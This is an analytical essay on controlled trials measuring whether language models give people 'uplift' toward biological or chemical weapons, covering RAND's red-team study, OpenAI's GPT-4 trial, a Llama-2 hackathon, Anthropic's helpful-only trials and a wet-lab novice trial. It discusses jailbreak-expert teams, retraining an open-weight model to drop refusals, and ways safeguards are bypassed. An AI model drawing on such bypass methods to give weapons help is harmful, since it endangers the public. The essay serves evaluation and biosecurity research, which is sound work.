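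That is plausible, but the result can't show how much the models helped, because no crimson cell worked with only the internet. Such a cell might have scored 1, which would suggest that the models helped beginners, or 3, which would suggest that they lowered performance. The teams also had little biology knowledge or practice with chatbots, so the effects of the two can't be separated. On biology alone, both crimson cells outscored the red cell that had LLM A, with 1.50 and 3.00 against 1.25. Mouton and colleagues think that red cell may have concentrated on operations at the expense of biology.

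### Did jailbreaking unlock the model?

The black cell scored 2 points more than the red cell with the same model and scenario. If the two teams had differed only in their ability to get past refusals, this would be strong evidence that LLM B could help an attacker and that its safeguards had kept this from showing in the red cell's score.

Mouton and colleagues checked the chat logs and talked with the team to see whether jailbreaking skill had influenced its performance, and concluded that it had not. They attributed the biology score mainly to diligent reading and a good understanding of the academic literature. On the operational side, the team hadn't relied on jailbreaks or on the model for the information behind its main tactics. This is the best available evidence on the question, and it counts heavily against the idea that the model provided something decisive. It is weaker evidence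 against smaller kinds of help, because chat logs don't show how the team would have spent its time without the model, or whether an exchange that contained nothing secret made a paper easier to follow.

The black cell's score is also not quite comparable with the others. The team started and finished late, so only four experts assessed its plan instead of eight, and they skipped the formal adjudication. The other plans' scores fell by an average of more than 0.50 points during that process. Subtracting 0.50 from the black cell's score gives 4.74, which is below the 5.11 that the best red cell scored with LLM A in an easier scenario.

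After this correction, the scores no longer support the claim that the jailbreakers wrote the best plan in the study, but they still lead in their own scenario, with 4.74 against the internet-only cell's 3.57. The correction is rough because it uses the average drop across other teams. Discussion might have lowered an unusually high score by more than that, or not changed it at all.

Luck could explain much of the remaining lead. The 12 red cells' scores averaged 3.37, with a standard deviation of about 0.86. If that spread is typical of such teams, an ordinary red cell would reach 4.74 roughly one time in thirteen. The chance would be somewhat lower in the third scenario, which the adjudicators considered one of the harder ones for biology. The black cell's result is therefore unusual, but one team is too little evidence for general conclusions about jailbreaking.

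Even if the black cell's score were measured perfectly, the study couldn't show how much the model contributed to it, because no team of jailbreak experts worked with the internet alone. Such a team might have scored 5.24 anyway, in which case the model added nothing to the black cell's score, or 3.57, like the internet-only red cell, in which case the model added 1.67 points.

### Jailbreak skill as a sign of research skill

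RAND recruited people who already had jailbreak skill rather than assigning it at random, so they may well have differed from the red cells in other ways. Getting a model past its refusals usually takes patience and persistence, which also help someone work through a difficult literature in an unfamiliar field. General research ability would then be a confounder, because it would help people both jailbreak a model and write a good plan.

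In a comment on Lizka's (2024) forum post *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs on viability of bioterrorism*, Jeff Kaufman suggested two explanations for the black cell's result. People who are good at jailbreaking may also be good at thinking creatively about how to cause harm, or the result may be noise from who happened to be in which cell. Lizka thought the gap in scores was enormous but treated it as little more than an anecdote because it came from a single team. Both of Kaufman's explanations fit what RAND found in the logs, and both could be partly true.

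More black cells would help with the noise but not with the confounding. Fifty teams of jailbreak experts who all had a model might beat fifty ordinary teams simply because they were better researchers. To separate skill from access, RAND would have needed to give the model to a random half of the jailbreak teams and a random half of the ordinary ones, and then compare the two gains:

**extra benefit from jailbreak skill = (experts with the model − experts without it) − (others with the model − others without it)**

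Being a good researcher raises both scores in the first bracket, so its effect mostly cancels out. Some of the problem would remain, because good researchers might also make better use of the model's answers. Training randomly chosen teams in jailbreaking would solve this, as would giving everyone a model that doesn't refuse, which some developers have done in their own trials.

### Who was on the team

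Mouton and colleagues concluded from the extra cells that red team composition appeared to be a "greater source of variability" than access to a model. In the third scenario, teams with a model scored from 1.25 to 5.24, while the average difference access made across the study was 0.22.

Scores varied between teams by much more than the average effect of access, but it is less clear that team composition was the reason. The eight red cells with a model were supposed to have a similar mix of skills, yet their scores ranged from 1.98 to 5.11. Some of that spread came from differences in how hard the scenarios were. Mouton and colleagues also mention that cells made different assumptions about how much they had to achieve, and that members had other deadlines and commitments. A team's list of qualifications captures only part of this variation. Comparing the average effect with the full range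 of team scores may also understate how much access matters, since a model could help some teams and hinder others, leaving an average effect near zero.

Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accepted RAND's lesson and simplified it, saying that who is on the team probably matters more than whether the team has a language model. His example was the black cell, whose score he described as almost double that of the corresponding red teams. It was almost double the average of the two red cells that had a model, 2.81, but only about 1.5 times the internet-only cell's score, or about 1.3 times after subtracting 0.50 from the black cell's score. Walsh notes that the team joined part way through the experiment, but not that its plan did not go through the formal adjudication. He also writes that the team was adept at interpreting the academic literature about language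 models, when RAND was referring to literature in biology. This error makes the result look as if it came from expertise in AI.

Walsh's criticism of the headline is more convincing. RAND announced the report by saying that chatbots don't increase the risk of a biological attack by terrorists or similar groups, but the researchers had tested only written plans. Walsh also points out that the same differences in score could have been statistically significant with many more participants, and that readers can't compare the results with those for other models because RAND won't say which models it used.

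### What the result says about the models of 2023

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the capabilities of the models available in summer 2023. Their study better supports a narrower claim, that giving teams like these the two products with safeguards on produced no measurable benefit. The teams with LLM B provide some evidence about capability, since they got plenty of answers but did no better. The researchers also reviewed all the chat logs and found nothing that gave teams a meaningful advantage over the internet. But they acknowledge that they did not test a model without guardrails.

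Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) noted in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the study also lacked a group with a model but no internet, so it can't show how well teams would have done with a model and no search to fall back on. Adding that group would not have helped measure uplift over the internet, which is what RAND set out to measure and what most decisions about risk depend on.

Later researchers have tried to make participants in these studies more alike. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study that set a minimum and a maximum level of expertise. For the biological scenarios, participants needed at least one completed college course in a relevant life science but could not have finished a degree in the field. Those limits would have excluded RAND's biologists and probably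 most of its beginners. But they concern scientific education, so two people who meet them could still differ greatly in how well they use a chatbot.

Gupta and colleagues cite RAND's null result and note that it covers models as of summer 2023. However, two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey (2025), held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that these could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They had no control group, so their work doesn't measure uplift and can't be compared with the 0.22 points. But it does make RAND's 2024 report a poor source on what models released after it can do.

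## Developers' trials that remove the need to jailbreak

RAND could not tell whether its jailbreak experts did well because they got more from the model or because they were good researchers. A developer can avoid this problem by giving participants a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI did this in a study it published in January 2024, but only for the biology experts, so nobody can say why the experts gained more from the model than the students did.

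### OpenAI's experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 experts with biology PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave a random half of each cohort access to the internet alone and the other half access to the internet and GPT-4. Everyone worked individually on five written tasks about the stages of making a biological weapon. Graders who didn't know whether a participant had GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the details needed to carry them out).

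| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Version of GPT-4 | Research-only, without refusals | Standard, with refusals |
| Daily use of language models outside the study | Very few | About half |
| Conversations that included a refusal or similar error | About 1% | About 10% |
| Gain in accuracy with GPT-4 | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Gain in completeness with GPT-4 | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

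None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it made. It noted that the gain in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. It found no effect on the time people took, and described the overall result as at most a mild uplift.

GPT-4's measured benefit was more than three times as large for experts as for students, but the experts also had a different model, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of refusals. The comparison between arms within each cohort is still sound. It estimates what the research-only model did for experts and what the standard model did for students.

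Refusals alone probably don't account for the gap. If the model refused a tenth of what students needed and they recovered none of it, the formula for refusals given earlier puts their full gain at 0.25 / 0.9, or about 0.28 points. OpenAI used GPT-4 to look for refusals and technical errors, and found them in 28 of the students' answers and 17 of the experts'. The 25 students attempted five tasks each, so 28 is about 22% of their 125 answers, which would raise the estimate only to 0.32. For the students' full gain to match the experts' 0.88, refusals would have to have removed 72% of it.

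The formula could easily understate how much refusals lowered scores, though. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later, more advanced steps, so one refusal could lower a score by several points. OpenAI observed that people with the standard version spent a non-trivial amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. Some students may also have stopped asking certain questions because they expected a refusal, and a count of refusals would miss those questions.

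The two versions also differed in style. The research-only model wrote longer lists (18 items versus 10 in one example), gave more numbers and cited web pages more readily, some of which it had made up. Since the completeness score rewarded detail, these differences could have raised the experts' scores even on questions that the standard model would have answered.

OpenAI found no effect of previous experience with language models on accuracy, but its groups were too small to rule one out. Any such effect might have favoured the students. The training OpenAI gave everyone may also have reduced the differences. Participants learned to ask the model for step-by-step work and supporting evidence, heard about common jailbreaks and typical errors, and had time to practise and ask questions. OpenAI argued that the research-only model made up for the experts' inexperience because they didn't need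 to know any jailbreaks. However, removing the need for jailbreaks doesn't make up for inexperience in asking good questions.

OpenAI made the use of GPT-4 optional, telling the treatment arm to use whatever sources they found most helpful. A small but significant fraction either never used the model or relied on it exclusively. OpenAI kept them all in the analysis and didn't adjust for how much they used it. It acknowledged that this may understate the model's strength, but argued that real attackers might also wrongly dismiss the tool. That is a good reason to report the effect of access, but this effect doesn't show how much the model would help someone determined to use it.

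The cohorts were mismatched because OpenAI, for security reasons, let only vetted experts use the research-only version. They worked at a secure site where staff confiscated their phones and a proctor watched their screens. OpenAI could still have separated the effects of expertise and refusals by giving some of the experts the standard version, which would have added no security risk.

OpenAI cautioned against comparing the cohorts, mainly because the students were older and better educated than it had intended, with a median age of 25. It also noted that a sample of 100 could reveal only very large effects, that GPT-4 had no web browsing or data-analysis tools, and that written answers don't show whether anyone could do the laboratory work. OpenAI kept the tasks and scoring rubrics secret, so outsiders can't judge how much a gain of 0.88 points matters.

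### A hackathon with both versions

A small experiment a few months earlier had handled the difference between versions better, but it lacked a control arm. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from beginners in biology to graduate students. Each participant used two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B side by side. The "Base" version had its normal refusal training, while outside developers had retrained the "Spicy" version to answer everything. They could do this because Llama 2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter.

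Every participant used both versions, so differences between people can't explain why one seemed more helpful. All but one participant said the Spicy version was much more helpful.

Participants had one to three hours to find out whether they could obtain the 1918 influenza virus. Gopal and colleagues asked them to state their pretended malicious purpose openly in every question, and 11 of the 17 followed this instruction closely. The instruction stopped most participants from using any jailbreak skill they had, whereas OpenAI had made such skill unnecessary for its experts. It was meant to imitate a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the Base version refused almost every openly malicious request. The contrast between the versions is therefore about as large as it could be, and larger than it would be for a user who hid the purpose of a question.

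The hackathon can't measure uplift over the internet because no group worked with the internet alone. Gopal and colleagues replied to this kind of objection that they were claiming only that models help people understand information and judge a plan's feasibility more quickly, not that models provide information people can't get elsewhere. But greater speed is also uplift, and testing for it would require a group without a model.

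Participants got less from the Spicy version than it could provide. None of them collected all the information needed for any route to the virus, although one came very close. By asking the right questions, the researchers could get the model to supply everything participants had missed, and they could get all the information for a complete route in under an hour. This comparison exaggerates what an ordinary skilled user could do, because the researchers had already worked out the routes and could recognise wrong answers. But it does show that participants still needed to know what to ask, even when the model didn't refuse.

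### Anthropic's trials with comparison groups

By mid-2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, listed a human uplift trial for only one of seven large developers, Anthropic, in *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). It listed none for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study was by then 18 months old, or for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI.

In Anthropic's trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Two contracting companies supplied the participants, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it was the most accessible alternative to the model.

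Anthropic ran trials like this on several models. *Strategic warning for AI risk*, written when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Anthropic's latest model, reported that the model gave novices "some amount of uplift". After tests that included such a trial, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help to require its stricter "ASL-3" protections, so it released the model with them in May 2025.

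Anthropic's 2026 trials mostly recruited people with PhDs. The largest with a control arm is in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In that trial, biologists without weapons expertise had 16 hours of working time to write a complete laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would make the procedure fail.

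| Who wrote the protocols | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with helpful-only Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Helpful-only Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The 12 biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than six others who had only the internet. With groups this small, the averages usually have to differ by about 1.1 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the measured benefit must have been large. Even so, none of the protocols would have worked. The best had two critical failures, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 critical failures notable.

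The comparison between models is less reliable. People with Opus 4.5 made fewer critical errors than people with the newer Opus 4.6, perhaps by chance or because they could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three. When Anthropic lists the groups, it describes only Mythos Preview as helpful-only. If the version of Opus 4.6 could refuse, refusals may have caused part of the 2.3-failure gap between it and Mythos Preview. Attributing the whole gap to greater capability would then repeat the mistake of comparing OpenAI's two cohorts.

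In the five runs without a person, the model did about as well as biologists using it, so there is no sign here that the participants missed a large part of what it could do. But five runs is a small sample, and the model had extra tools in those runs. A skilled person might also have got more from the model than either the biologists or the automated runs did.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos 5 on a task concerning new chemical agents. Seven PhD chemists used an early helpful-only version of the model, and three had only the internet. Anthropic describes the result as "significant uplift" over the control group. With groups this small, the difference between their averages would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so the trial would miss many differences that matter. Three unusually weak or strong chemists could also easily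 change the result.

### Adding an expert in language models

Most of these trials selected people for their scientific training, which is a poor guide to how well they use a chatbot. In another trial of Mythos 5, Anthropic tried to address this by giving each of five teams an "LLM power-user", someone highly practised with language models, alongside a PhD biologist and an operational expert. Each team had to devise a catastrophic biological scenario. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, although every plan had critical gaps.

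Having a power-user on every team makes the trial less likely to underestimate the model because of poor questions. But every team had the model, so "uplift" means the participants' own judgement of how much it helped. Anthropic had used a similar design with ten biologists, who worked with Mythos Preview without power-users. Outside experts judged the uplift in that trial and found no plan that was both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

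Anthropic has also used a harmless task that was unlikely to provoke refusals, so participants could use the final version of Mythos 5 instead of a special version. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting rice against an engineered disease. Three were general microbiologists and three were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three generalist teams outperformed all the specialist teams, and Anthropic suggested that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge".

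That is a strong conclusion to draw from six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places in a fifth of such exercises by chance, so the result fits Anthropic's interpretation, but it would also be unsurprising if specialists had a small advantage. Anthropic also had no teams working without the model, so it didn't measure how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. When it repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist teams and three generalist ones, the specialists came out slightly ahead.

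Anthropic estimated what participants could have done without AI by asking graders and the participants themselves. Graders thought the Mythos 5 teams' work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. For Mythos 5.1, seven of nine participants thought they couldn't have completed the task without the model. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who reviews system cards, quotes similar figures for Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In two scenarios with 16 participants each, 13 and 14 respectively said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model.

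These judgements are opinions about something nobody observed, from people who had just spent 16 hours working with the model. They may well be right, since a task that takes experts weeks is hard to finish in two days. But they also depend on the task. Graders put the work done with Mythos 5.2 at 15 working days, far below the figure for Mythos 5, but that doesn't mean the newer model is less useful.

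Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should clarify how high these numbers must be to trigger its next threshold. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't cross that threshold. But it objects that the decision depends heavily on the subjective judgement of perhaps fewer than ten experts, and criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent check of the chemical and biological evidence.

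### Reasons to remove refusals

A helpful-only model refuses almost nothing, so the observed effect no longer depends on whether participants can get past refusals. Researchers don't have to recruit jailbreak experts, who may be unusual in other ways, or teach volunteers to jailbreak. They also don't have to assume that paid participants will keep trying as long as an attacker would.

The version without refusals resembles a model that some attackers could obtain. They might steal a model's weights, or find a jailbreak that works reliably after release. If the model is open-weight, they can simply download the weights. Gopal and colleagues report that retraining the model to produce the Spicy version cost $200, compared with at least $3 million to train the original.

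A helpful-only result can also remain valid after a product's safeguards change. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, two months after launch, Anthropic changed Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests. Fable 5 is the public version of the model underlying Mythos 5. A June trial of the product would have been out of date by autumn even if the underlying model hadn't changed, while a helpful-only trial would still apply to that model, though not to its successors.

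### Reasons for caution

A school, a company or a regulator can't learn from a helpful-only trial what the public product does for its users. The difference can be very large in biology and chemistry. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a set of graduate-level science questions, but 55.56% if refusals counted as wrong answers. Neither figure quite matches what a user would experience, because Anthropic designed Fable 5 to hand blocked biology questions to a weaker Claude Opus model instead of simply refusing them. A participant might therefore get a usable answer, but not the one the stronger model would have given.

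Removing refusal training may change more than a model's refusals. OpenAI's research-only model gave longer and more detailed answers, so a helpful-only trial could overstate what the ordinary model would do for someone who got past its safeguards. A helpful-only trial could also understate this. Testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave over-optimistic plans and presented guesses as facts, and Anthropic thinks these faults may be worse in the helpful-only version, which still sometimes refused. A helpful-only result is therefore not a reliable upper limit on what the model could do.

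Anthropic could measure these differences by giving both versions the same harmless tasks, but it says it did not directly compare them for Mythos 5. It expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That is reasonable for two versions of one model, but the trials were small enough that even a modest difference in behaviour could affect the results.

Another problem is that only the developer can supply a helpful-only version of a closed model, so outside researchers depend on its cooperation. Security rules may also keep that version from the people a study is about. OpenAI withheld it from the students, whose results would have been more relevant to whether AI helps people with little training.

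Participants still have to open the assistant and use it well. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, two chemistry experts rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it zero. They may have asked for different things or applied different standards, but refusals are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Anthropic's science fellows said they needed their subject knowledge to phrase questions that produced useful information. Testers who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, so the same helpful-only model can help one participant much more than another.

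### Combining capability and safeguards

If a trial of a helpful-only model finds no uplift, the result can be reassuring without any evidence about safeguards, as long as the trial was large enough and participants used the model well. The same result from a public product is reassuring only if the product's safeguards keep working. If a helpful-only trial does find uplift, the developer has to show that safeguards will keep the dangerous help from most people who would misuse it.

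Anthropic's argument for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed this pattern. Anthropic judged from helpful-only trials and other tests that the model might replace world-class experts in a few areas of biology. It then released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that restrict advanced biology, and planned to offer Mythos 5's biological abilities only to vetted users. It concluded that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons was low, but higher than for any earlier model and very uncertain. It thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) described the same division between a public version and one for approved organisations.

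Anthropic states this conclusion in words and does not multiply uplift by the chance that safeguards fail. Multiplying them would probably give the wrong answer, because the people who get past safeguards are not a random sample of users. Suppose a helpful-only model raises success by 30 percentage points for the most skilled tenth of users and by 18.9 for everyone else, an average of about 20. Suppose also that half of the skilled users and 1% of the others get past the safeguards.

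Overall, 5.9% of users get past the safeguards, and multiplying this by the average uplift gives 0.059 × 20 = 1.2 points. Calculating the groups separately gives 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 + 0.9 × 0.01 × 18.9 = 1.7 points, about 40% more, and skilled users account for roughly nine-tenths of that total. A developer that recruits ordinary participants for its uplift trial and skilled attackers for its safeguard tests would miss this difference if it combined the averages. It would need to know how much the model helps the kind of people who defeat the safeguards.

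Even a good estimate of that number would apply only to written plans. Epoch AI, a research group, argues in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that such evaluations are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It thinks answering the most sceptical critics will probably require studies in which people do the physical work.

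## Novices in a biology laboratory: the Active Site trial

The Active Site trial tested whether novices could do laboratory work, which can't be judged from written plans alone. In the summer of 2025, novices with the best models then available were no more likely to complete the trial's main sequence of tasks than novices with only the internet. The researchers recorded in detail how much participants used the models and asked about their earlier experience, but the trial can't show how people practised at using the models would have performed.

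### Eight weeks without an instructor

Hong and colleagues recruited people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half were in a biological field. They attended 39 four-hour laboratory sessions and received hourly pay and a completion bonus.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid with pipettes, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence, a stand-in for building a virus from its genetic code. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

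Before random assignment, all participants took a four-hour course on language models that wasn't tied to any company's product. It covered writing prompts, uploading images and documents, and dealing with false answers, and the exercises didn't use the study's tasks. The trial therefore compares people with and without access to models after both groups had brief training.

Participants in the treatment arm could switch freely between models from the three companies. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended. Refusals probably had little effect because safety classifiers were off and the materials were low-risk, but Hong and colleagues don't report how often the models refused.

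### A null result with little statistical power

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The one-sided P-value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. Active Site notes that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. Two more successes in the group with models would have raised its rate to 7.8%, above that of the group without.

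| Completed | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The respondents included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. Their median forecasts were also too high, at 12% without models and 27% with them. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

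The low success rates left the trial with little power to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%. The result is therefore good evidence against the 40% success rate the researchers had planned for, but weak evidence against a doubling of the odds.

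Cell culture came closest of the individual tasks to a significant difference (P = 0.059). Participants with access to models also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average, within the limits of the trial, and in fewer attempts. The P-value is one-sided, and Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several tasks, so the evidence would be weaker under a stricter analysis.

After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that uses the data on each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that people with language models would be 1.42 times as likely as people with only the internet to complete a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of people could complete such a task with the internet alone, about 28% could do so with language models, though anything from 15% to 52% would be compatible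 with the data.

People with access to models also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The 22 comparisons overlap heavily, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so they are weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be. Still, the result fits the pooled estimate, and the models most likely helped a little.

Hong and colleagues say the pooled estimate probably rules out effects above about 2.6-fold. This limit accounts for chance and for variation between tasks and participants like those in the trial, but not for the possibility that other people would use the models better. It applies to novices who had four hours of training and were free to ignore the models.

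### How much people used the models

Only two of the 77 people in the treatment arm are known to have never opened a model, and both left the trial within 48 hours. People in this arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day and used the models more than any single website, but some used the models very little.

Hong and colleagues also found that 40% of participants in the arm never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can be the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong in an experiment. The true figure may be somewhat lower because the count leaves out images sent to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all tokens and didn't let the researchers export files.

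Correcting for people who never opened a model makes little difference. The complier formula raises the cell-culture effect from 13.6 percentage points to about 14.7, even after adjusting for the four people in the control arm who admitted to using AI. The formula still counts people who barely used a model as users.

Within the treatment arm, people who used the models more did not do detectably better at cell culture. Each additional standard deviation of use, measured in tokens per session, was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (interval 0.71 to 2.73). When use was measured in images, the odds ratio was 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues conclude that this "argues against a simple dose-response relationship" between access to models and results.

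The data don't support much of a conclusion either way, because participants chose how much to use the models. Someone whose cells kept dying, for example, had more reason to ask for help than someone who succeeded on the first attempt.

Ability could also distort the comparison of heavy and light users. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture, and Hong and colleagues don't report adjusting for this.

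Another problem is that token counts cover everything a participant asked about, while the outcome is success at one task. A participant might have used most of her tokens on DNA assembly and hardly asked about cells.

Even without these problems, the interval for tokens is wide enough to include both a large benefit and moderate harm. So the finding doesn't show that using the models was useless, and the 1.39 is not an estimate of the effect of heavier use. To measure that effect, the researchers would have had to randomly vary how much people used the models, for example by coaching half of the treatment arm throughout the trial.

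### What the per-protocol analysis selected

Twenty-five participants left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis includes them, but a second, per-protocol analysis drops them, leaving 64 people in each arm. In the per-protocol analysis, 79.7% of people with access to models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, and the P-value was 0.025, down from 0.059 in the main analysis.

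The analysis selected participants mainly on attendance. They had to attend at least 35 of the 39 sessions or finish all five tasks early. They also had to use their assigned tools at least once, but a single web search was enough. Someone in the treatment arm who came every day and never opened a model could therefore count as having followed the protocol, so we can learn very little from the analysis about people who used the models well.

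According to the published counts, the analysis removed 13 people from the treatment arm and 12 from the control arm, and two people in each group had succeeded at cell culture. Because their success rates were similarly low, at 15% and 17%, including them in the main analysis had diluted the difference between the arms. Excluding them raised the difference from 13.6 percentage points to 17.2, with an interval from about 1.5 to 32.

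That figure estimates how much the models helped people who kept coming to the laboratory. It is less reliable than the main result, because access to a model could have affected who stayed. Similar numbers of people were removed from each arm, which is reassuring, but the kinds of people who left may still have differed.

### Prior experience with language models

Hong and colleagues tested whether the models' effect on cell culture depended on participants' earlier experience with language models, and found no significant relationship (P = 0.12). They planned this test before they knew which arm each participant was in.

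The estimate suggests, unexpectedly, that the models helped experienced users less than inexperienced ones. For each standard deviation of extra experience, the benefit of having models, expressed as an odds ratio, was multiplied by 0.57 (interval 0.28 to 1.16). This could easily be chance, and the evidence gives no good reason to believe it. But it also doesn't support the idea that the trial would have found a larger effect if its participants had reported more experience.

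It doesn't refute that idea either, because the test was likely to detect only a very large difference. The width of the interval implies that the test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of experience only if each standard deviation of experience multiplied the models' benefit by about 2.8. Models were associated with a rise in success at cell culture from 55% to 69%. For someone one standard deviation more experienced than average, the rise would have had to be from 55% to about 86%. A smaller difference could still matter a great deal for estimating what a skilled user could do.

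The measure of experience was also weak. Participants rated themselves, and Hong and colleagues don't give the questions behind the rating. They do tabulate results from a questionnaire on language models, but it covered how useful and easy to use participants found them. Average answers were almost the same in both arms (3.8 and 3.9 out of 5), but a person can find a chatbot easy to use and still use it badly. Errors in such ratings tend to make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

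The timing of the baseline surveys is another problem. The trial's design diagram puts them at session 5, after random assignment, and the methods description gives no other date. By then, people in the treatment arm could have spent up to 16 hours working with the models, while those in the control arm had spent none during the study. If that changed how people rated themselves, the ratings aren't comparable between arms. The distortion is probably small for questions about what people did before the trial and larger for questions about how useful models are. Surveying participants before assignment would have avoided the problem.

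The four-hour course may also have narrowed the differences by teaching beginners some of what experienced users already knew. That would be a benefit if the aim was to make participants more alike, but it means the trial can't show how much experience matters among people without training.

### AI use in the control arm

In a survey at the end of the trial, four of the 76 people in the control arm said they had used an AI tool during the study. Two had done so once and two occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Another 65 said they never had, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four didn't change any of the trial's conclusions.

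These answers may understate AI use, since participants might not want to admit breaking the rules against it, but the error would have to be large to change the conclusion. If all seven who gave no answer had also used AI, the complier formula would put the cell-culture effect at about 16 points instead of 14.7. Contamination is therefore a poor explanation for the trial's null result.

### Why the models helped so little

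The same models had scored very well on written tests, and Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit for novices on computer-based biology tasks. Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between those test scores and their own result, and say both could be true.

Test scores may overstate how much models help novices. Experts write the test questions in technical language. Unlike experts, novices often can't recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text, and participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

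The other explanation is that participants did not use the models as effectively as they could have. The large differences in use and the missing images fit this explanation, and four hours of training may not have been enough. If this explanation is right, the trial understates what novices more proficient with the models could have done.

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. Between weeks two and eight, for example, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of the models' limitations. But someone who asks vague questions and gets vague answers would also lose confidence in a model, even if it could have answered a better question.

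The best evidence so far comes from the participants' conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The two organisations first looked at how participants chose materials and a method for DNA assembly, the part of the task that could be done entirely at a computer.

The original analysis overstated how many people in the treatment arm failed for lack of practical skill. It counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, which implied a 21% success rate for the practical work. But many had requested several candidate materials, with the correct ones among them. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that 27 people had used the wrong materials in their last attempt and four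 more had used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded, which raises the success rate to 41%.

If better advice had led all 60 to the right materials and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be 32% of the treatment arm, compared with 18% of the control arm. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at the practical work. But it suggests that the advice people got at the computer could have greatly affected the result.

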